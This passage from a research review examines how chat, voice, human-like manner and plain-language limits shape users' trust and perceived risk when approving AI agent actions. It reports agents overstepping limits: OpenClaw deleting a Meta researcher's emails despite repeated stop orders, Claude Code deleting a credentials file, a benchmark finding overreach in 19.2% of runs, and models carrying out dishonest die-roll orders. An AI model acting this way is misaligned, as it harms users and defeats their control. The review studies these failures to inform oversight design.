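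*Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks* (2026), an earlier study by the same group, helps explain why people might like a chatbot and still not depend on it. Figliè, Caputo and colleagues had 20 people, mostly computer science students, use both a chatbot and a dashboard, then interviewed them. Twelve rated the chatbot more useful, and two the dashboard. When speed mattered, 15 would choose the chatbot and three the dashboard. When they needed to be confident in the answer, 18 would choose the dashboard, two would use both, and nobody would choose the chatbot alone.

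Participants liked the chatbot because it saved them from finding the right screen, remembering figures and comparing them. One said that "you don't even need to think about it". They trusted the dashboard because they could see the numbers behind a conclusion. Some who doubted the chatbot asked it the same question again to see whether the answer changed, and one wanted to know how the system retrieved its information before believing it. Participants who lacked confidence with the dashboard tended to blame their own inexperience, while those who lacked confidence in the chatbot more often blamed the chatbot.

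These participants knew that language models can make things up, which few of the people looking for houses in Delft in 2022 would have had reason to consider. Experience with chatbots may have made the public less quick to trust a chat interface. That trust could rise again, since GPT-4 and GPT-4o are old models by now and users of newer ones may see fewer mistakes.

### Hearing and reading

People also speak to agents and hear them reply. According to the University of Leeds' *Alexa, does listening to you change my risk perception?*, psychologists have generally assumed that people judge information the same way whether they hear it or read it. Researchers tested this in three experiments. In the first, participants either heard or read about the advantages and disadvantages of five new technologies, including vaccine strips and nanotechnology in food packaging, then rated the risks and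 benefits of each. Listeners were more likely than readers to think the benefits outweighed the risks.

In the second experiment, listeners also had more positive feelings about the technologies, and these feelings widened the gap between perceived benefit and perceived risk, as the affect heuristic predicts. The third experiment also included familiar technologies such as nuclear energy and pesticides. For these, it made no difference whether people listened or read, presumably because they already had settled feelings about them.

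These are the only experiments here that measured perceived risk itself, and they support the idea that the medium can change it even when the facts stay the same. The university's summary gives the direction of the effect but not its size. The participants listened but did not converse, and they judged technologies in general, not something about to happen on their own computer. If the result holds for such actions, speech should matter most for those that people have not approved before. Someone who has deleted files for twenty years probably has a settled feeling about deletion, but may not have one about letting software negotiate with a stranger.

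*Trust by Interface* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found a different pattern with health information. Its 16 participants asked GPT-4 health questions through a text chat, an Amazon smart speaker and a homemade talking robot, then rated their trust in the information. Text had the highest average rating, but only its lead over the robot was significant (p = .024). The difference between text and the smart speaker was negligible (p = .628), so the study is not evidence that people trust text more than speech, and it had too few participants to be good evidence that they trust the two equally.

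The interviews are more useful. Several participants found reading easier than listening, because their attention wandered in the voice version and they could not go back to what they had missed. One liked text because "I can see everything and I know exactly what I want to ask". Familiarity mattered most to their trust, and the text chat reminded some of them of WhatsApp. One participant would use voice for everyday questions, and the researchers concluded that people favour text for serious ones. This suggests that people who approve actions by voice may feel better about an action but find its details harder to check.

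### Why the format might matter

In 1991, the information systems researcher Iris Vessey proposed cognitive fit theory, the idea that people solve problems better when the form of the information suits the thinking the task requires. A graph is good for spotting a trend and a table for looking up an exact number. If the form is wrong for the task, people have to translate the information in their heads, which takes effort and leads to mistakes. A chat gives one answer after another, so it should suit a request for a single fact, while a dashboard keeps many figures in view and should suit a decision that depends on comparing them.

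This is roughly what happened with the 134 managers, whose chatbot lost its advantage as the tasks required them to combine more information. The theory fits the details less well. Finding the day with the lowest consumption means comparing values, which should be easy on a chart, but the managers did it faster by chat. Figliè and colleagues suggest that learning to use the dashboard took more time than its charts saved. Cognitive fit theory also addresses performance rather than trust, so it doesn't explain why investors who answered identical questions felt differently about a form and a chat.

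This suggests that the best format for an approval prompt depends on the decision. A sentence may be enough for a user deciding whether to send one email, but a user deciding which of 214 files are safe to delete needs to see a list.

Another possible explanation is ease of processing, which psychologists also call fluency. People tend to judge information that is easy to absorb to be familiar, true or safe, even when the ease comes from something irrelevant, such as a clear typeface. This could explain why people trusted the housing chatbot more than the web page, which took them over a minute longer per search. It also fits the interviews in the health study. It may also explain the results for the GPT-4 chat in the loan study, if its smooth explanations made people feel they understood when they didn't.

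Other results count against the fluency explanation. The managers found the chatbot easier but were no more willing to rely on it alone. People trusted the robo-advisor's chat more than the form, even though the chat took 288 seconds on average and the form only 162. The chat may still have felt easier, since answering one question at a time may be less tiring than facing a page of them, but Hildebrand and Bergner did not measure how easy either version felt. The Leeds experiments are also hard to explain by fluency. If listening is harder than reading, as the participants in the health study thought, then people who heard about a new technology should have liked it less than people who read about it.

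Hildebrand and Bergner's own explanation is that taking turns builds trust. They cite an experiment by Sprecher and colleagues in which strangers who took turns in a 12-minute conversation liked each other more than strangers who did not. People may respond to software the same way, even when it has no name, avatar or warm tone. Of the three explanations, this one best accounts for the investors' warmer feelings about the plain chat. The scripted chat in the loan study also involved taking turns and did not increase trust, but He and colleagues asked whether the system was reliable, competent and predictable, not whether it seemed to care. Both results make sense if taking turns improves how people feel about a system without changing how capable they think it is.

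If that is right, chat framing would mainly affect how risky an action feels, and the effect would be clearest when people answer quickly. These experiments didn't put anyone in that situation. Participants had a task to concentrate on and advice to consider, and no prompt interrupted them during other work.

### From taking advice to giving permission

People who take advice have another chance to notice a mistake before they act on it, but users who approve an agent's action may not get one.

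Of these studies, the second robo-advisor experiment comes closest to a permission grant. Hildebrand and Bergner gave 309 investors 100,000 virtual coins each and asked how much the robo-advisor should manage. Chat users were more willing to delegate, as well as to agree. They handed over 62.7% on average, compared with 55.7% for form users, and 19.4% of them handed over everything, compared with 7.8% of form users.

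But participants could not lose money, and only one of them, drawn at random, would receive 1% of any profit in real money. Investing all the coins was therefore arguably the sensible choice, and if so, the chat users chose better than the form users. The portfolios also matched the investors' risk profiles, so investing more was not a mistake in the way that approving a harmful command is. And the investors made one decision about an amount, whereas an agent's user may face dozens of yes-or-no decisions about particular actions, some of them irreversible.

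People may also treat controlling a machine differently from getting advice. Gupta and colleagues cite an experiment on autonomous vehicles by Antrobus and colleagues, in which people were more satisfied and more confident with a spoken interface than with a touchscreen, but trusted the two about equally.

Even if chat had a large effect on trust, we would not know how it affects perceived risk, because chat could make a mistake seem less likely without making it seem less serious.

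## Does a human-like manner make an action seem less risky?

Investors trusted Hildebrand and Bergner's friendly robo-advisor chat more than the plain one, so an agent's manner may matter as well as the chat format. A common worry is that anthropomorphism, or attributing human qualities to something that isn't human, makes an agent's actions seem safer than they are.

The worry is that human-like cues, such as a name, a face or a chatty tone, make a system seem more human, that people trust it more as a result, and that this trust makes them see less risk in what it proposes. Any of these steps could fail. Cues are also distinct from perceived humanness, because two people can use the same chatbot and only one of them may feel that it has a personality.

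Cognitive trust is confidence that someone is competent and reliable, while affective trust comes from warmth and a sense that they care. A client might trust a brusque accountant with a tax return but never confide in them. When an agent is about to delete files, the chance that it picks the wrong ones depends on its competence, not its warmth.

### A financial adviser in eight versions

Reani and colleagues tested the chain with 1,256 people, over 90% of them American, who each asked an AI financial adviser how to invest their savings. The adviser had a photo of a person or a picture of a computer, was called "David" or "bot#156", and wrote in a friendly, conversational style or a distant, procedural one. Each participant saw one of the eight combinations at random.

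After receiving a recommendation, participants used seven-point scales to rate how human the adviser seemed, their cognitive and affective trust in it, and how risky it would be to follow its advice. They also rated their own knowledge of finance.

Communication style raised perceived humanness the most, by 0.29 points. The photo raised it by 0.20 points, which was borderline significant, and the name by only 0.01. Style is also the most relevant of the three cues, because an agent doesn't need a name or a face, but every approval prompt is written in some style. Still, the most human-like version scored only 0.57 points higher than the most machine-like one, and the differences between the eight versions explained 1.6% of the variation in perceived humanness.

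None of the cues, alone or in combination, had a significant effect on either kind of trust. Reani and colleagues analysed how participants' ratings were related to each other, but they do not report whether perceived risk differed between the eight versions. That comparison would have been the most direct test of whether a human-like design makes advice seem safer.

### Adding up the paths

Reani and colleagues write in their abstract that anthropomorphism indirectly reduces perceived risk by increasing both cognitive and affective trust. Their regression tables support only part of this. Each additional point of perceived humanness was associated with 0.218 points more cognitive trust and 0.401 points more affective trust. Each additional point of cognitive trust was associated with 0.359 points less perceived risk, but each additional point of affective trust was associated with 0.105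 points more. Perceived humanness also had an association of 0.120 points with perceived risk that neither kind of trust accounted for.

To get the effect along an indirect path, multiply the numbers along it. The total is then

0.120 + (0.218 × −0.359) + (0.401 × 0.105) ≈ 0.084

which matches what the researchers found when they left trust out of the model. Overall, then, people who found the adviser more human saw slightly *more* risk in its advice. The path through cognitive trust did lower perceived risk, by about 0.078 points, but the other two paths outweighed it. The association between affective trust and higher risk was barely significant (p = .048) and disappeared in fuller models, so it is safest to conclude only that warmth did not lower perceived risk.

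The results also depended on how much people thought they knew about finance. The table shows how much perceived risk changed with each additional point of perceived humanness, for people who rated their knowledge at about 2.3 out of 7 and for those who rated it at about 5.6 out of 7.

| | Low knowledge | High knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.042 | 0.161 |
| Indirect, through cognitive trust | −0.093 | −0.060 |
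| Sum | −0.051 | 0.101 |

The path through affective trust would add roughly 0.03 to each column, bringing the figures to about −0.02 for people with low knowledge and 0.13 for people with high knowledge. A more human-seeming adviser was therefore associated with almost unchanged risk ratings among novices and somewhat higher ratings among people who felt knowledgeable. In the abstract, the researchers describe the indirect effect at high knowledge as positive, but the figure they report for cognitive trust is negative.

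The path through cognitive trust fairly clearly weakens as knowledge rises. The evidence that the direct association grows is less firm, because that interaction was not significant in the main regression. All of these effects are tiny. Even if the sum of −0.051 for novices were entirely causal, changing the design from the most machine-like version to the most human-like one would lower their risk ratings by only about 0.03 points on a seven-point scale.

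### Why the causal claim is weak

Reani and colleagues randomly assigned the adviser's design, but they could not assign how human it seemed to participants or how much they trusted it. Participants gave all their ratings in one sitting, after seeing the recommendation. Someone who already thought the investment was sensible might have rated it as safe and concluded that the adviser was competent. This would produce the same link between cognitive trust and low risk, but trust would be the result and not the cause.

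People's general attitude toward AI could also produce some of the correlations, since those who like AI may find a chatbot more human and more trustworthy without one impression causing the other. Answering habits could have a similar effect, because some people choose high numbers for every question, which would make humanness, affective trust and risk appear to rise together. The researchers acknowledge that their analysis does not establish a causal sequence, and suggest manipulating trust itself in future experiments.

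Although the experiment found no direct effect on trust, the human-like style could still have increased trust, though probably only slightly, by making the adviser seem more human. The style raised perceived humanness by 0.29 points. If each of those points caused a 0.218-point increase in cognitive trust, the style would add only about 0.06 points, which an experiment of this size would usually miss.

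### Changing the manner and asking about risk

In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2024) had 2,165 American adults ask a simulated chatbot prepared questions about health, medication, careers, travel and cooking. The chatbot introduced its answers with either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found", and about half the participants also heard the answers in a synthetic voice.

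The voice made the chatbot seem more human and its answers seem more accurate, but did not change perceived risk. The chatbot's use of "I" did not change how human it seemed, and had no overall effect on perceived risk. It made answers about medication seem less risky and answers about careers seem riskier, but each effect changed the odds of a higher risk rating by only about a tenth.

Reani and colleagues overstate this experiment's result when they cite it as showing a clear effect of anthropomorphism on perceived risk. But the experiment may also have missed an effect, because Cohn and colleagues asked how risky it would be to rely on an answer "if the system got this information wrong". That question covers the severity of a mistake but not its likelihood. The accuracy ratings are closer to a measure of likelihood, and those did improve with the voice. Hearing the answer spoken may therefore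 have made a mistake seem less likely, but no less serious.

The best evidence that a warm manner lowers perceived risk comes from a study of online shopping. *Rethinking conversation styles of chatbots from the customer perspective* (Xiao, Yazan and Situmeang, 2024) reports an experiment in which 320 people were given a chatbot that was either warm or cold and either competent or incompetent. Warmth lowered perceived risk, but competence did not. Competence made people more willing to accept the chatbot, but this acceptance did not explain how risky they thought it was.

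This is the opposite of the investment study, where competence went with lower perceived risk and warmth did not. Because Xiao and colleagues varied warmth and competence directly, their result is better evidence of cause. However, they compared a warm chatbot with a cold one, so a cold manner may have put people off more than a warm one reassured them. The two studies may also have involved different kinds of risk. A shopper may worry about being cheated, and warmth could suggest goodwill, while an investor needs the adviser to be right. Agents can raise both worries. Deleting the wrong file is mostly a failure of competence, but a user might also wonder whether an agent is acting in their interest when it bargains with a seller or gives out an address.

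Two of the same researchers later tested whether a chatbot's warmth changes what people do. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six difficult factual questions and a chatbot that answered half of them wrongly. The warm version gave the same answers as the neutral one, but opened with "Amazing question!" and added emojis and emotional words. When the chatbot was wrong, the odds that a participant agreed with it were roughly twice as high with the warm version (p = .030).

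Yazan and colleagues emphasize the warm style's effect on agreement with wrong answers, but the estimated effect was almost as large when the chatbot was right (p = .057). This looks more like a shift in bias, with people agreeing more readily whatever the answer, than a loss of sensitivity to whether the answer was right. The warm style didn't significantly change whether people looked anything up. Looking things up seemed to be a personal habit, as 82 participants visited ordinary websites for every question and 63 never did. Participants rated the neutral chatbot 4.78 out of 7 for warmth, so people may already find an ordinary chatbot fairly warm.

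### When seeming human does not bring trust

*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) tested the link between humanness and trust in live conversations. In the study, 2,400 people in six countries chatted for about four minutes with versions of GPT-4o about everyday subjects such as food. The most human-like version had a name, used slang and emojis, varied its response speed, showed empathy and asked friendly follow-up questions.

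People rated the human-like version 0.39 points more human on a five-point scale than the most machine-like version, but no more competent or intelligent. They then played a game with real incentives in which they chose how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot. On average, they entrusted practically the same number to both versions, and the researchers could rule out a difference of more than a fifth of a standard deviation. People had noticed the human-like manner, since they wrote more in response to it.

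Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that human-likeness builds trust only when people also think that the system is competent and shares their goals. The claim about competence is consistent with a correlational study by Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*. They asked 410 Americans which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, then offered advice that supposedly came from ChatGPT. People who thought ChatGPT was more intelligent changed their answers to match its advice more often, while those who thought it had more capacity for feelings such as happiness or guilt did so slightly less often.

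Colombatto and colleagues also found that people who thought ChatGPT was more conscious said they trusted it more in general, but were no more likely to take its advice. Questionnaires alone would have missed that this trust was not reflected in people's choices.

The effect of a human-like manner may also vary by country. In the experiment by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, human-like versions raised stated trust in Brazil, while the version with a human-like design but little sociability lowered it in Japan. Each country had only about 100 people per version, and the researchers treat these comparisons as exploratory.

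*CompanionSim* (Anthis, Díaz and Shelby, 2026) found no such differences among 3,646 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, India and Nigeria. Indians and Nigerians trusted chatbots more to begin with, but people in all four countries reacted similarly to companion-like behaviour, such as claiming to have emotions or a personal history. On average, this behaviour made chatbots seem slightly less human and less trustworthy. Claims of a relationship with the user, including endearments such as "my darling", were among the most damaging. But participants read transcripts of simulated conversations, and affection may seem stranger to an onlooker than to the person receiving it.

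Other experiments suggest that human-like features can make something seem riskier. Reani and colleagues describe one by Kim and McGill in which gambling machines had human eyes. The eyes raised perceived risk among people who felt they had little power and lowered it among people who felt powerful. Aubel and colleagues varied how human a bank's service robot looked, and perceived risk did not simply fall as the robot became more human-like. One explanation is the "uncanny valley", unease about something almost but not quite human. Another is that an emotional tone sounds like salesmanship, which might be why people who felt they knew finance were more wary of a human-seeming adviser.

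Kim and McGill's result could matter for approval prompts, which give people the power to stop an action. A friendly agent might seem safer to someone who feels in charge of it, and more dangerous to someone who can't follow what it is doing. None of the experiments cited here tested this.

### Saying "I'm not sure"

An agent's manner also includes how certain it sounds. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes how training can favour certainty over accuracy, partly because the people who rate models' answers often prefer confident ones. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reviews earlier research in which models writing in English were less accurate when they expressed certainty in words. A sentence such as "These files are definitely safe to remove" may therefore make removing them seem less risky without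 good reason.

An agent can express doubt in a way that tells the user what might go wrong and where to look, such as "I think these files are left over, but I haven't checked whether another program uses them". However, expressing doubt does not always make people more careful. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* cites a study by Xu and colleagues in which expressing a medium level of uncertainty increased trust, perhaps because admitting some doubt seems honest.

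*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports an experiment comparing ways of displaying uncertainty. Marking it on individual tokens (words or parts of words) made people agree with the AI more. Showing it for the whole answer made them less confident in their own final decisions. People given an intermediate display clicked fewer links and did fewer web searches, but did not agree with the AI more often. They may have treated the display as a substitute for checking. A label such as "low risk" in an approval prompt could have the same effect.

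### From following advice to granting permission

These findings apply to agents only if the impression an agent makes changes how risky a particular action seems, and that judgement changes whether the user approves it. In the investment study, Reani and colleagues didn't test the second step. They asked participants how risky the advice was, but not whether they would follow it. Participants also spent an average of 43 minutes on the study, while a user may answer an approval prompt in seconds. If people rely more on feelings when they are in a hurry, warmth could matter more for prompts than it did for investments. If users don't read the prompt, its tone can't affect them, but their general impression of the agent still could.

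People would also have to trust an AI's actions as they trust its advice, and they may do so only in part. *Delegating or Doing?* (2026) cites earlier research in which trust was the factor most strongly correlated with people's willingness to delegate to AI. But the students in *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) gave an agent wide latitude for advice and low-stakes work, and wanted to confirm actions that were irreversible or visible to other people. They regretted unauthorised actions, not incorrect output. Participants in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) also distinguished between how much work an AI should do and who should make the important decisions. These are mostly preferences about agents in general, and people may not stick to them when a confirmation prompt interrupts their work.

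Competence may matter even more for agents than for advisers, because an agent can choose the right action and still carry it out badly. If the pattern for financial knowledge also holds for knowledge of computers, a competent-sounding agent would most reassure the users who cannot read its commands, who are also the least able to notice when the reassurance is wrong. But the investment study measured how much people thought they knew, and users who are confident about computers may not understand the commands any better.

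Finally, participants in these experiments had only one short encounter with a chatbot, so the effect may not last with repeated use. A friendly phrase that is pleasant in the first approval prompt may go unnoticed or become irritating by the fortieth.

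## What happens to perceived risk when people give orders and set limits in plain language?

Giving an agent orders and limits in plain language could also make its actions seem safer than they are. Users can set a broad goal without thinking through the steps, and a limit stated in words may feel like a safeguard even if no software enforces it.

### Speaking and the sense of control

The "sense of agency" is the feeling of controlling one's own actions and, through them, events in the world. If speaking a command gives people less of this feeling than pressing a key, they may also feel less responsible for the result. This could lower or raise perceived risk. Someone who feels detached from an action may think less about what could go wrong, but Slovic found in his work on hazards that people tend to dread risks they cannot control.

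In *Empirical Evidence for a Diminished Sense of Agency in Speech Interfaces* (2015), Limerick, Moore and Coyle compared voice commands with key presses. They measured the sense of agency indirectly, through an effect called intentional binding. When a person presses a key and a tone follows, the press seems to happen slightly later than it did and the tone slightly earlier, so the gap between them seems shorter. Involuntary movements have the opposite effect, which is one reason researchers treat binding as a sign of agency.

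Participants watched a clock hand that went round once every 2.56 seconds, and reported where it had been when they acted or when they heard the tone. The researchers compared these reports with others from trials in which the action produced no tone, or a tone sounded by itself. If someone places a key press 20 milliseconds later when a tone follows it than when none does, and places the tone 25 milliseconds earlier when a key press causes it than when it sounds by itself, their total binding is 45 milliseconds.

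In the first experiment, 14 people either pressed Enter or said "Go", and a tone sounded half a second later. Average binding was almost identical, at 45.6 milliseconds for the key and 45.9 for the voice, but the voice results varied so much between people that only the figure for the key differed significantly from zero. The real delay was also longer for speech, at about 800 milliseconds, because participants felt that they had acted when they began the word, but the computer counted from the end of it.

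The second experiment corrected this and shortened the delay to 300 milliseconds. Binding now averaged 94.1 milliseconds for the key and −10.1 for the voice, though neither figure differed significantly from zero. Limerick and colleagues conclude that speech reduces the sense of agency, but they don't report a test of the difference between voice and key. With 13 usable participants and such varied results, that difference could be due to chance.

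Later experiments point the other way. In *Words of Agency*, Pascolini, Stephenson and colleagues asked people to hold down a key for as long as the gap between two events had seemed to last. When a computer played both sounds, the 29 participants in the analysis held the key for an average of 1.05 times the true interval. The figure fell to 0.92 when their own key press caused the second sound, and to 0.96 when they caused it by saying "go". Both were significantly lower than 1.05 but did not differ significantly from each other. Participants also rated their control over the sound about equally for speech and key presses. Two further experiments again found that the interval seemed shorter when speech caused the sound, an effect known as binding.

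Pascolini and colleagues also found binding when participants watched an experimenter press the key, even though the participants reported little control over the result. Binding is therefore an imperfect measure of how much control people feel. All these experiments also involved a single word and a sound that followed almost immediately, whereas an agent may work for minutes and reach a result the user did not foresee. The experiments give little reason to believe that speaking an order makes its consequences feel remote, and they provide no evidence about typed chat, where the user presses keys anyway.

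### Orders that leave out the harmful step

An order in plain language can also leave out how the agent should reach the goal. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) studied how people use this freedom when they can profit from dishonesty. Participants saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for every point reported, so reporting all sixes paid the most. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others instructed a simple program to do it.

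| How participants made the report | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | about 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each possible roll | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train the program | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

These figures come from an experiment with 597 people. A second experiment, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, gave similar results among those who delegated.

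Someone writing rules has to spell out the lie, for instance by telling the program to report a six whenever the die shows a two, while someone who turns the dial towards profit asks for the same lie without stating it. Köbis and colleagues argue that leaving the lie unstated reduces the discomfort of seeing oneself as dishonest. But they found no clear pattern when they asked participants about their moral emotions, so the experiments are better evidence of the behaviour than of its cause.

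The dial also made it easy to count as dishonest. Only one of its seven positions was honest, so a person who set it at random would have counted as honest about 14% of the time. The differences remained when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead, but careless dial-setting would have inflated those numbers too. This problem doesn't affect the drop in honesty from 95% to 75% among people who wrote explicit rules, which the researchers had not expected, so delegating may make cheating easier even when the instructions leave nothing out.

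In another experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in their own words, so they could be as vague as they liked. One, quoted in Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025), told the agent to do what it thought was right, then added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad". But by the participants' own classification, only about 25% of the instructions asked for dishonesty, roughly the same as with explicit rules and far below the 85% or so of people who did so with the dial.

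Independent readers put the figure at 40%. Most of the difference came from instructions that they thought asked for a little cheating. Some writers may have hinted at something they did not want to admit, or the readers may have seen hints in innocent wording. Plain language lets people give vague orders, but it doesn't make everyone do so. People using the dial could choose profit as a ready-made goal, while people facing an empty text box had to come up with their own.

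People who received these instructions were also less likely than AI models to follow them. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the fully dishonest orders in the die game and a similar game about taxes, although refusing cost them money. Four language models carried out about 95% in the die game and 60% in the tax game. Those models are old, and newer ones may refuse more often. Still, when an agent simply complies, the person who gave the order loses the chance to reconsider that a human assistant's objection would provide.

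An everyday order can leave out the harmful step even when the user is being honest. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes an example from research led by Yubin Qu of Griffith University, in which Claude Code received a cleanup job and deleted every file it found, including the only copy of a credentials file. A user who asks for a cleanup probably pictures a tidy folder. To delete the credentials file by hand, the user would have had to select it or type its name, and might have noticed the mistake.

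If people judge risk partly by feeling, as Slovic and colleagues argue, a step that never comes to mind cannot alarm them. This is a plausible extension of the die experiments, but they didn't test it, because nobody rated how risky an order seemed. The participants also stood to gain from the step they left unstated, so some may have avoided stating it on purpose. A user who loses a credentials file gains nothing from the deletion and simply didn't foresee it. Research on moral distance can't show how often that happens.

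### Instructions and enforced rules

Users can try to prevent such surprises by adding a limit, such as "don't delete anything until I approve". The protection this gives depends on where the system stores the limit and what checks it.

A language model produces each output from its context, the text available to it at that point. The context contains the user's messages, the developer's instructions, and anything the agent has read, such as emails or files. A limit that the user types becomes part of this text. The model will usually follow the limit, but may misread it or give more weight to something else. If the limit drops out of the context, the model acts as though the user had never written it.

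An enforced rule, like the permission rules in Claude Code, takes effect after the model has chosen an action. An ordinary program checks the tool call against the rules, regardless of what the model has concluded about the user's wishes. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, built a program of this kind to apply rules that users write in advance. It sits between the agent and its tools and can allow a call, block it, or ask the user.

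Enforced rules can fail too. Yan's program uses a language model to sort tools into categories. If the model labels a dangerous tool harmless, the rule meant for that tool may not apply. A rule can also be too narrow, for example if it blocks deletions but lets the agent overwrite a file with an empty one. But an enforced rule still applies no matter how long the conversation gets or how persuasive an email is.

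In a chat, users may have trouble telling an instruction from a rule that software enforces. An agent can reply "Understood, I'll check with you first" in either case. A settings page shows which rules are in force, while an instruction scrolls out of sight with the rest of the conversation.

The wording and position of an instruction also affect how well it works. Köbis and colleagues tried to stop the four models from cheating by adding one of three messages: a statement that dishonesty violates principles of fairness, a statement that inaccurate reporting of die rolls is dishonest, or an outright ban, under which the model was "not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances". They put each message either in the developer's instructions or at the end of the user's. GPT-4 usually stopped cheating whichever message it received. The other three models mostly kept cheating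 in the die game unless the ban came at the end of the user's instructions. A general request to be careful may therefore leave a user thinking the agent is more restrained than it is.

### The inbox that an agent emptied without approval

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment research at Meta, lost control of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can manage email and calendars. According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, Yue had tried it on a test inbox for weeks and had come to trust it on small tasks. She then gave it access to her real inbox and asked what it would archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began archiving and deleting hundreds of emails without showing her a plan.

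Yue used her phone to try to stop the agent. Screenshots on programmer Simon Willison's blog show that she wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01 p.m., "Stop don't do anything" a minute later and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent carried on, and one of its commands included the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue had to run to the computer hosting the agent and shut down its processes. Her messages, like the original limit, were only text in a conversation, but shutting down the processes left nothing running that could delete an email.

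Yue blamed compaction. When a conversation grows too long for a model's context, the software replaces earlier parts with a shorter version, which may leave out details. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and she said that the agent lost her instruction as a result. When she later asked whether it remembered being told to wait, the agent said that it did and that it had violated the instruction. This doesn't refute her explanation, because her question had just put the instruction back into the context.

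The cause is still uncertain. Someone suggested to Yue that other instructions might have encouraged the agent to be proactive. She replied that she had deleted all such instructions she could find but might have missed something, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, reports that Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake". The mistake was understandable, because weeks of testing had given her reasonable evidence about how the agent sorted emails. But the test inbox was too small to trigger compaction, so she could not learn from it whether her instruction would survive compaction. Her trust may have been well calibrated for the small inbox but too high for the large one, and she would have seen no sign in the conversation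 that the risk had changed.

### How often agents exceed their orders

In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that agents went beyond what their users had authorised in 19.2% of 6,864 test runs. They built 286 test tasks from 44 documented cases of such overreach and ran each task with four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, at two levels of reasoning effort and in three agent programs. The rate of overreach ranged from 10.5% for the best combination of model, effort and program to 26.6% for the worst.

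Each task includes the user's instruction, criteria for completing the task, and a list of actions the user has not authorised. A run counts as overreach if the agent performs any action on the list, whether or not it does harm. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent finds the right fix, but also uses the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code, although the user had authorised it only to consult the forum.

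The test environment did not block any of the listed actions, so only the agent's interpretation of its instructions could stop it from taking them. A language model judged the results, and a person who checked 100 runs agreed with 97% of its decisions about overreach.

Zhang and colleagues built their tasks from known failures and added pressures that might lead an agent to overstep. Their claim that a user who delegates five tasks can expect overreach in one therefore goes too far, and the rate in ordinary use could be much lower. But they counted only the actions on each list, so they may have missed other kinds of overreach in the same runs.

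The figure also combines different kinds of limits. Some users forbid an action outright, while others, like the one with the programming error, never mention it and rely on the agent to understand what the request covers. The 19.2% is therefore closer to the rate at which agents misjudge or ignore the scope of a request under difficult conditions, and is not the rate at which they break explicit instructions.

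Users might not notice much of this overreach. The agent took an unauthorised action in 19.1% of the runs in which it completed its task, almost the same share as in all runs, so completing the task does not show that the agent stayed within its limits. More than a third of the overreach occurred in tasks where the unauthorised action did no direct harm. A user who sees finished work and no damage may conclude that the agent is obeying its limits and give it more freedom next time.

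Zhang and colleagues compared 87 pairs of tasks that differed in what might lead the agent to overreach. Agents did so more often under ordinary pressures (23.5% of runs) than when the task contained malicious instructions (17.6%). Someone who thinks of AI risk mainly as hacking may therefore feel too safe when asking an agent to do routine work with trusted files.

Agents that consulted the user before finishing overreached in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that did not. Asking may have helped, but the agents chose when to ask, and they may have asked more often in tasks where they were less likely to overreach anyway. The simulated user also refused every proposal outside the original request, which a real user might not do.

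### How wording changes what an agent buys

The exact wording of an instruction matters a great deal for some purchases. In *Preference Is Not Permission*, Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026) tested 16 models as shopping agents. They gave each model a description of a shopper and a product, along with a standing instruction about when to buy, and varied only the instruction.

The table shows how often the models went ahead and bought clothing or shoes. In the favourable case, the product suited the shopper, could be returned and had a normal price. In the doubtful cases, the product information was missing or contradictory on the point that mattered most to the shopper, such as whether a shoe would be wide enough.

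| Instruction, in brief | Favourable case | Doubtful cases |
|---|---|---|
| Buy only if confident, and ask if there is any doubt | 34% | 0% |
| Buy if it clearly fits, but check when unsure | 63% | 0% |
| Complete the purchase of a suitable item | 94% | 22% |
| Buy the best match without checking back if it looks suitable | 97% | 35% |
| Just buy the best match and don't bother checking | 97% | 36% |

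The biggest change came from dropping the request to check. The instruction in the middle row does not tell the agent to skip confirmation, but the models behaved almost as if it did. A person who writes it may assume that the agent will ask about anything questionable. In 60% of the purchases they made on weak evidence, the models had themselves marked the evidence as missing or conflicting.

Permissive wording also weakened protection against irreversible purchases. The models held back from 92% of purchases that the shopper could not return when given the most cautious instruction, but only 17% when given the most permissive one. Someone who tells an agent not to bother checking may have an ordinary, returnable purchase in mind, and so authorise an irreversible one without considering it.

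Shimizu and colleagues asked 15 people to take the shopper's place and choose how far the agent could go without confirmation. Even in the favourable case, participants did not allow an automatic purchase in 37 of 63 answers, and in most of those they wanted to confirm first. The purchases were imaginary, and participants often disagreed with each other, so no single wording would have suited them all.

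Some limits stated in words worked very well. When a product cost 20% more than the shopper's stated maximum, the models almost never bought it (0.4% of cases), although some bought every time the price was below the limit. A maximum price is easy to check, and the researchers showed the model the comparison directly. Requests to buy something "suitable" or to ask "when unsure" require judgement.

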